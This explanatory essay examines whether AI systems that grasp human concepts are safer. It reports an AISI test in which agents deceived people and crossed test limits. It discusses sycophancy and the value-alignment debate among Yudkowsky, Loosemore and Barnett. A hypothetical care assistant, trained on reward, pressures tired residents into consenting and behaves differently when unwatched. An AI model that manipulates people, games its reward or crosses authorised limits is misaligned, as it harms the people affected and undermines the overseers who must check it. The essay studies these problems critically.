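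Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to complete its task and kept looking for a way to do so. The testers had given it open internet access and switched off the developer's filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve by the permitted route. This mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had everything they needed.

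Agents went beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these appear to have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, so its rate was about one in five. AISI warns that the conditions were unusual and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also isn't sure when the agent understood it was dealing with the real world, or how far it believed the situation was fictional.

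The incident is good evidence that a system can adopt manipulation as a means. This is a narrow version of Hinton's argument that influence over people is a useful subgoal for many tasks, including some that have nothing to do with people. The budgeting assistant could do the same if its task is to get the woman's savings to £5,000 by June, since a false warning about her job might work better than another chart.

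The deception is much weaker evidence of a lasting aim, because it served a goal the testers had set. To show that a system had an aim of its own, researchers would need to find it pushing people the same way in unrelated tasks, continuing after the task was finished, or resisting a change of instructions. An agent did leave public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. This comes a little closer because the activity outlasted a single run, but it was still about the challenge.

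A task can be open-ended, though. If the insurer tells an agent to keep renewals as high as possible, the agent always has a reason to try to influence the customers. Bales's point about ambitious goals applies here, even though the goal is the insurer's.

The attempt also failed, which counts against the idea that such systems can already handle people as easily as an adult handles a toddler. AISI finds this less reassuring, because in several cases only human vigilance prevented success. It is now restricting agents' internet access, monitoring tests as they run and checking that the tasks can be solved as intended.

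### Laws and company thresholds

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

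An operator whose chatbot lies to people to sell them ruinous loans clearly risks breaching the article. Approval training is a harder case because the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation, but the article also covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that isn't their objective. The second ban might not protect the susceptible users in Williams's experiment, since being gullible isn't a disability or an economic situation.

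A slanted edit to a post would rarely do enough harm to count. Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined other parts of the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, and concluded that such edits are legal. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence an election, but a tool that polishes posts isn't intended for that. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, but the researchers doubt that judges would apply this requirement to a slant that is neither false nor illegal.

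Developers also set their own limits. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework originally listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, but the April version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and has safeguards to enforce this. OpenAI also said that persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria, which concern severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

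The severity argument is reasonable, since most persuasive effects fade quickly. Relying on existing rules is less convincing, because a ban on political manipulation doesn't cover money, health or relationships, where people ask for advice most willingly. thezvi objected that a company shouldn't defend only against dangers it can describe in detail. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

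In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. Google can then release the model only after its reviewers accept a case that the remaining risk is tolerable. The reviewers may consider whether competitors already offer something similar with weaker safeguards, so one careless company could lower the standard for others.

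The threshold is about what a model can achieve. That makes sense, because in Google DeepMind's (2026) experiment, the number of manipulative tactics a model tried poorly predicted their effect. But Google calls the threshold exploratory, gives no figure for "substantially", and classes manipulation as misuse, meaning someone deliberately uses the model to cause harm. A separate part of the framework covers models that might evade human oversight.

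Neither company's framework was designed for a model like the sycophantic GPT-4o, which OpenAI released ten days after it dropped persuasion from its list. That model didn't need exceptional persuasive ability, because it told people what they already wanted to hear. OpenAI afterwards promised a more relevant check, saying it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold a model back for bad behaviour even when users like it.

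## Does the same grasp make AI safer?

A care home gives its residents a talking assistant and tells it to make sure everyone takes their medicine. Joan, who is 84, refuses the evening tablet that stops fluid building up in her legs. A machine with no concept of consent might tell a carer to hide the tablet in her jam, which would satisfy the instruction as written. A system that grasps "consent", "harm" and "what the manager meant" would help only the residents who agree to be helped. It could ask Joan why she refused, learn that the tablet gets her out of bed four times a night, and ask her doctor whether she could take it in the morning.

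Some researchers think a better grasp of human concepts generally makes AI safer. Many of the oldest fears about AI concern machines that do what people say and not what they mean, and a better grasp of concepts makes that less likely. It also lets people set limits in ordinary words, such as "never pressure anyone", that no programmer could fully write out as code. If these researchers are right, the progress in step 1 of the five-step argument makes AI less dangerous.

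### Machines that take wishes literally

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates these fears in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. If the user's mother is inside a burning building and he wishes for her to be far from its centre, the device may throw her out of the building. The device also has a Regret Button, and it avoids any future in which the user presses it. But if a flaming beam crushes him as he reaches for the button, he never presses it, so the outcome still meets the device's criteria.

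In a similar scenario, an AI that has to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that this story contradicts itself. A machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its information goes out of date and it has to cut some calculations short. It would also know that horrified protests from its makers are good evidence of a mistake. To carry on with the plan, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't.

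Loosemore also discusses a safeguard called "checking code", which compares the machine's plans with what its programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had objected that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore replies that a machine that must check before it acts would have to ask about the rewiring first.

The 2014 paper predicts that a machine with this contradiction in its design would modify itself "to make itself safe". The later version, Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), says only "(probably) safer". A reader replied with an example in which programmers define benevolence by a formula, B001, and build a machine to maximise it. The machine may work out that the programmers would have preferred another formula, B002, but it has no reason to switch because it was built to maximise B001.

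A machine that understands what its makers want but does something else contradicts itself only if its goal is to do what they want. A student who memorises old exam papers knows that the exam is meant to test his understanding of chemistry. He hasn't made an error of reasoning, because he wants the grade.

Loosemore was more accurate about the design of successful AI. He expected it to depend on a great many small parts influencing one another, as in a brain, rather than on rigid logical rules. Language models are much closer to the brain-like design. But he also expected such systems to be "inherently stable", and the sycophantic GPT-4o and the agent that invented people are evidence against that.

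### Why a machine might share our concepts

A machine can't respect consent if it has a different idea of what consent is. AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect different minds to form similar concepts. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, but someone can predict what the air will do to a tyre from its temperature and pressure, ignoring nearly all the other detail. Wentworth suggests that in most of the world, too, only a small summary of a system matters to things far away from it, that people's everyday concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind would learn the same ones.

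The evidence about objects fits this idea, since AI systems arrived at many of the same dimensions as people in the odd-one-out tests. But the systems had learned from human writing, so they may have absorbed our concepts from it even if the world doesn't favour them. A system that had learned only from raw sensor readings would be a better test.

Consent is also a harder case than air because it depends on human law and custom, and societies have disagreed about its limits. Still, anything that has to predict people would benefit from the concept, because people behave differently when they have agreed to something. The hypothesis therefore gives some reason to think that capable systems will learn what consent is, but no reason to think they will act on that knowledge.

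Sunayana Rane and colleagues argue that AI systems and people need to share concepts before they can share values, because what people value depends on how they sort things into categories. Suppose a resident refuses every white tablet because white tablets once made him sick. An assistant that sorts medicines by what they treat sees him take one blood-pressure drug and refuse another, and concludes that he doesn't care much about his blood pressure.

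Rane and colleagues analyse this kind of mistake mathematically and propose that a system should infer a person's values and concepts together. In outline:

P(values, concepts | choices) ∝ P(choices | values, concepts) × P(values, concepts)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The system considers each possible pair of values and concepts, and favours a pair if it explains the person's choices well and was plausible to begin with. "He wants to stay healthy and sorts tablets by colour" explains the refusals better than "he doesn't care about his blood pressure", which doesn't explain why he takes the pink tablet.

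If they are right, a safe assistant needs a good grasp of people's concepts. A con artist needs one too, because he has to know what his victim considers trustworthy.

### Barnett's challenge

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger more optimistic. He agrees that they never expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values. But he says they did expect it to be hard to get a function that people could use to judge how good or bad any outcome is.

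Understanding values isn't enough to provide such a function, because a machine that understands them might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when people ask it about right and wrong, and Barnett thinks its answers are nearly as good as an average person's. A developer could therefore use a model like this as a rough substitute for human judgement. As evidence that MIRI had expected worse, Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Soares called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AI systems to fail at that sort of task.

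Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, since 1996, that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting something into the system's preferences rather than just its predictions. Because human wishes are complicated, there is more to put into those preferences and more that can go wrong.

Bensinger asked how an AI's skill with language would help people control a superintelligence. Someone suggested making AI systems think in written words, so that people could read their reasoning. Bensinger accepted that language models had made useful research of this kind possible, but doubted that this research solved a major part of the problem.

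Another reply compared Barnett's idea to phoning a random stranger and asking what is good. A programmer could add that to a machine in a few lines of code, but nobody would say it made the machine safe. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a model's concepts are already inside the system that decides. This is a good answer about speed and knowledge, but it leaves open whether the decision depends on those concepts. Goltsev's account of a model that wrote fluently without its J-space suggests that a model's output doesn't always depend on them.

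A year later, Barnett admitted that careless wording had led people to misread him. He restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. That is a stronger claim than saying that they understand instructions, and everyday experience largely supports it. For example, a chatbot asked for a short email to a grieving friend doesn't write a single word just because that would be shortest.

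### Knowing what people want and acting on it

People often summarise the objection to this optimism with the title of Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In a passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger points out that programmers have to write a machine's goal before they fully understand human values. Their imperfect version continues to determine the machine's behaviour even after the machine has become clever enough to see what they should have written. Barnett takes this to mean that the genie cares too much about the goal it has and not at all about what its makers intended.

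Bensinger had in mind a goal that programmers write as code. Nobody writes a language model's goals that way, but developers do choose what to reward. A model can interpret a badly worded instruction, but training reinforces whatever is rewarded, even if the developers meant something else. This is why training on approval can go wrong. A good grasp of concepts therefore protects people much better from badly worded instructions than from badly chosen rewards.

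Suppose the developer of Joan's assistant trains it by giving it one point for every dose a resident takes. The care home has told it to respect refusals, and it can correctly explain consent. If it asks residents in the morning whether they would like their tablets, 70 in 100 say yes. If it waits until they are tired and says "Let's get these out of the way before your daughter rings", 90 in 100 say yes. The second approach earns 20 more points per 100 doses offered, so training makes the assistant more likely to use it.

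In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) foresaw this problem in systems that learn their values by asking people questions. A system with a good model of people could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired or especially alert, and ask ambiguous or leading questions.

In this case, a better grasp of consent makes the assistant harder to catch. An inspector would soon find out about tablets hidden in jam, but a more capable assistant would have records of Joan saying yes every evening. Loosemore's checking code doesn't help much either, because it stops a machine that acts before asking. This assistant asks first, and the problem is how it asks.

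An optimist can reply that the developer should use the model's grasp of consent in the reward. A second model could read each conversation and award the point only if Joan understood the choice and was free to refuse. In the discussion of Barnett's post, Stephen McAleese pointed out that models that provide rewards can start from pretrained language models, so they should have the same knowledge of human concepts. Training could then strengthen respect for consent directly.

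This remedy is an improvement, but it rewards the assistant for conversations that the second model accepts. If that model wrongly accepts 2% of manipulative approaches and the assistant tries 1,000 of them during training, about 20 will pass. Some of those will score higher than an honest question because more residents say yes to them. The developer would need other checks, such as a nurse who asks Joan the next day what she agreed to and why.

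One participant in the Barnett debate pressed sceptics on how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that the model's decency could be fake, but he finds it more plausible that good behaviour carries over from training to new situations, as it often does in people.

The developer can test this without settling what the model feels. It could offer the care assistant more points per dose, give the assistant reason to believe that nobody will read the transcripts, and see whether it still accepts a refusal. If the assistant does so across many such tests, it would be fair to say, for practical purposes, that it cares about consent. If its respect for refusals depends on whether it thinks it is being watched, its ability to define consent well does little to protect Joan.

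An AI might be safe without sharing all human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the most important motivations for safe instruction-following are those that make an AI reject options for going rogue. The care assistant would have to reject deception and pressure, including kinds its developers never thought of, but it wouldn't have to love the residents or have a complete theory of a good old age. This leaves more room for error than trying to copy human values exactly, but the AI would still have to grasp the concepts and be motivated to act on them.

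### Whose concepts?

Even an assistant that understands and respects consent may meet cases that the concept doesn't cover. The researcher Kaj Sotala illustrates this with a flat world in which a rectangle marks a forbidden area. When an inhabitant discovers a third dimension, it is unclear whether the forbidden area extends upwards for ever or he may pass over it. Landowners faced this question when aeroplanes arrived, and the law eventually limited ownership of the air above their land to a certain height.

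The care assistant might discover that residents agree to more after a particular piece of music at dinner. Playing music isn't lying, and most people wouldn't call it pressure. The residents can judge whether it undermines their consent only if someone tells them about the effect. If the assistant settled the question itself, it would be deciding for them how their concept of consent applies to a new case, even if it broke no rule.

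In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, takes this problem to an extreme. He asks what we could sensibly tell a superintelligent AI to do, setting aside whether it would want to follow our instructions. Such an AI would probably have options that people can't imagine, so nobody can give a direct example of one. So he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by these humans. The humans succeed only if they do what the ants want, as the ants understand it.

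| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and kill anteaters, without developing science | Colonies die of a disease that nobody investigates |
| Anything that brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study freely, but help only in familiar ways | They identify a deadly fungus, but colonies still collapse |
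| Give the ants information, but not intervene | They can point out food, but can't explain infection |
| Act on what they learn, if ants could recognise the action | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves ant hills and ant life unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, who never leave Earth |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council of humans guesses, and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

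The last memoir resembles proposals for an AI that is uncertain about people's preferences and learns them by observation. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could form a view about near-light-speed travel would no longer be much like an ant. If the council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would govern by its own idea of what is good for them. The council understands the ants as well as anyone could and wishes them only well, but it still controls their lives because they can't notice, refuse or reverse its decisions.

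Conitzer admits that the analogy may not fit the AI we get. Future systems might be only somewhat better than people, in which case people could still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. Or they might be far better at a few things and worse at others, which he thinks could still end in disaster. He also accepts that some readers may find a few of the memoirs tolerable. His argument is much less worrying for today's systems, because a nurse can explain to Joan everything relevant to her tablet.

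A mild version of the problem already exists. If Joan took eleven medicines that affect one another, she couldn't follow all the reasons for a change to them. If she had advanced dementia, relatives and doctors would have to work out what she would have wanted. But they can disagree with each other, and a court can overrule them, whereas nobody outside the council can correct it for the ants.

### Misreading a limit or ignoring it

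Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that it sometimes does things it isn't authorised to do. Whether a better grasp of concepts would help depends on why the model does them.

The model may have misunderstood the limits, either because the instructions were unclear or because it could define "authorised" without always recognising an unauthorised step, like the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested on other concepts. If so, clearer instructions and a better grasp would help, and the optimists' argument holds. Or the model may have identified the limit correctly and crossed it because that helped to finish the task. A better grasp wouldn't fix that, and might help the model find ways around the limit.

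The model sometimes stayed within its limits, which fits both explanations, since people also misread some rules and ignore others.

The company could describe each forbidden step to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it was allowed. If the answer is usually no, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, although a step may be easier for the model to judge in isolation than in the middle of a long task.

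The pattern of errors would be better evidence. Suppose the company ran 1,000 tasks and crossing the limit was useful in half of them. If the model crossed it 40 times when that was useful and 38 times when it wasn't, confusion would be the better explanation. If the counts were 75 and 3, the model was probably crossing the limit to get something done. A confused model should also refuse some steps it had permission to take.

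The two explanations can also overlap. If training rewards finished tasks, a model may learn to interpret unclear limits loosely, just as Joan's assistant learned to treat a tired "yes" as consent. The model would then misunderstand the limit partly because training had rewarded such misunderstandings.

In a real incident, it can be hard to tell whether an AI misunderstood what it was doing, as with the agent that tried to manipulate a software maintainer. Faulty instructions can't fully explain the agent's behavior, which counts against simple confusion over the task. But AISI couldn't tell how far the agent believed the situation was fictional, so it may still have misunderstood.

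Whatever the cause, Barnett's "usually" is too low a standard for systems that act by themselves. If a model stays within its limits in 99.9% of tasks and its users give it 10,000 tasks a day, it will cross those limits in about ten tasks a day. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but she may not find out what an agent has done until it is too late to undo it. Outsiders could judge the cause better if developers published how often a model crossed a limit that it could correctly state.
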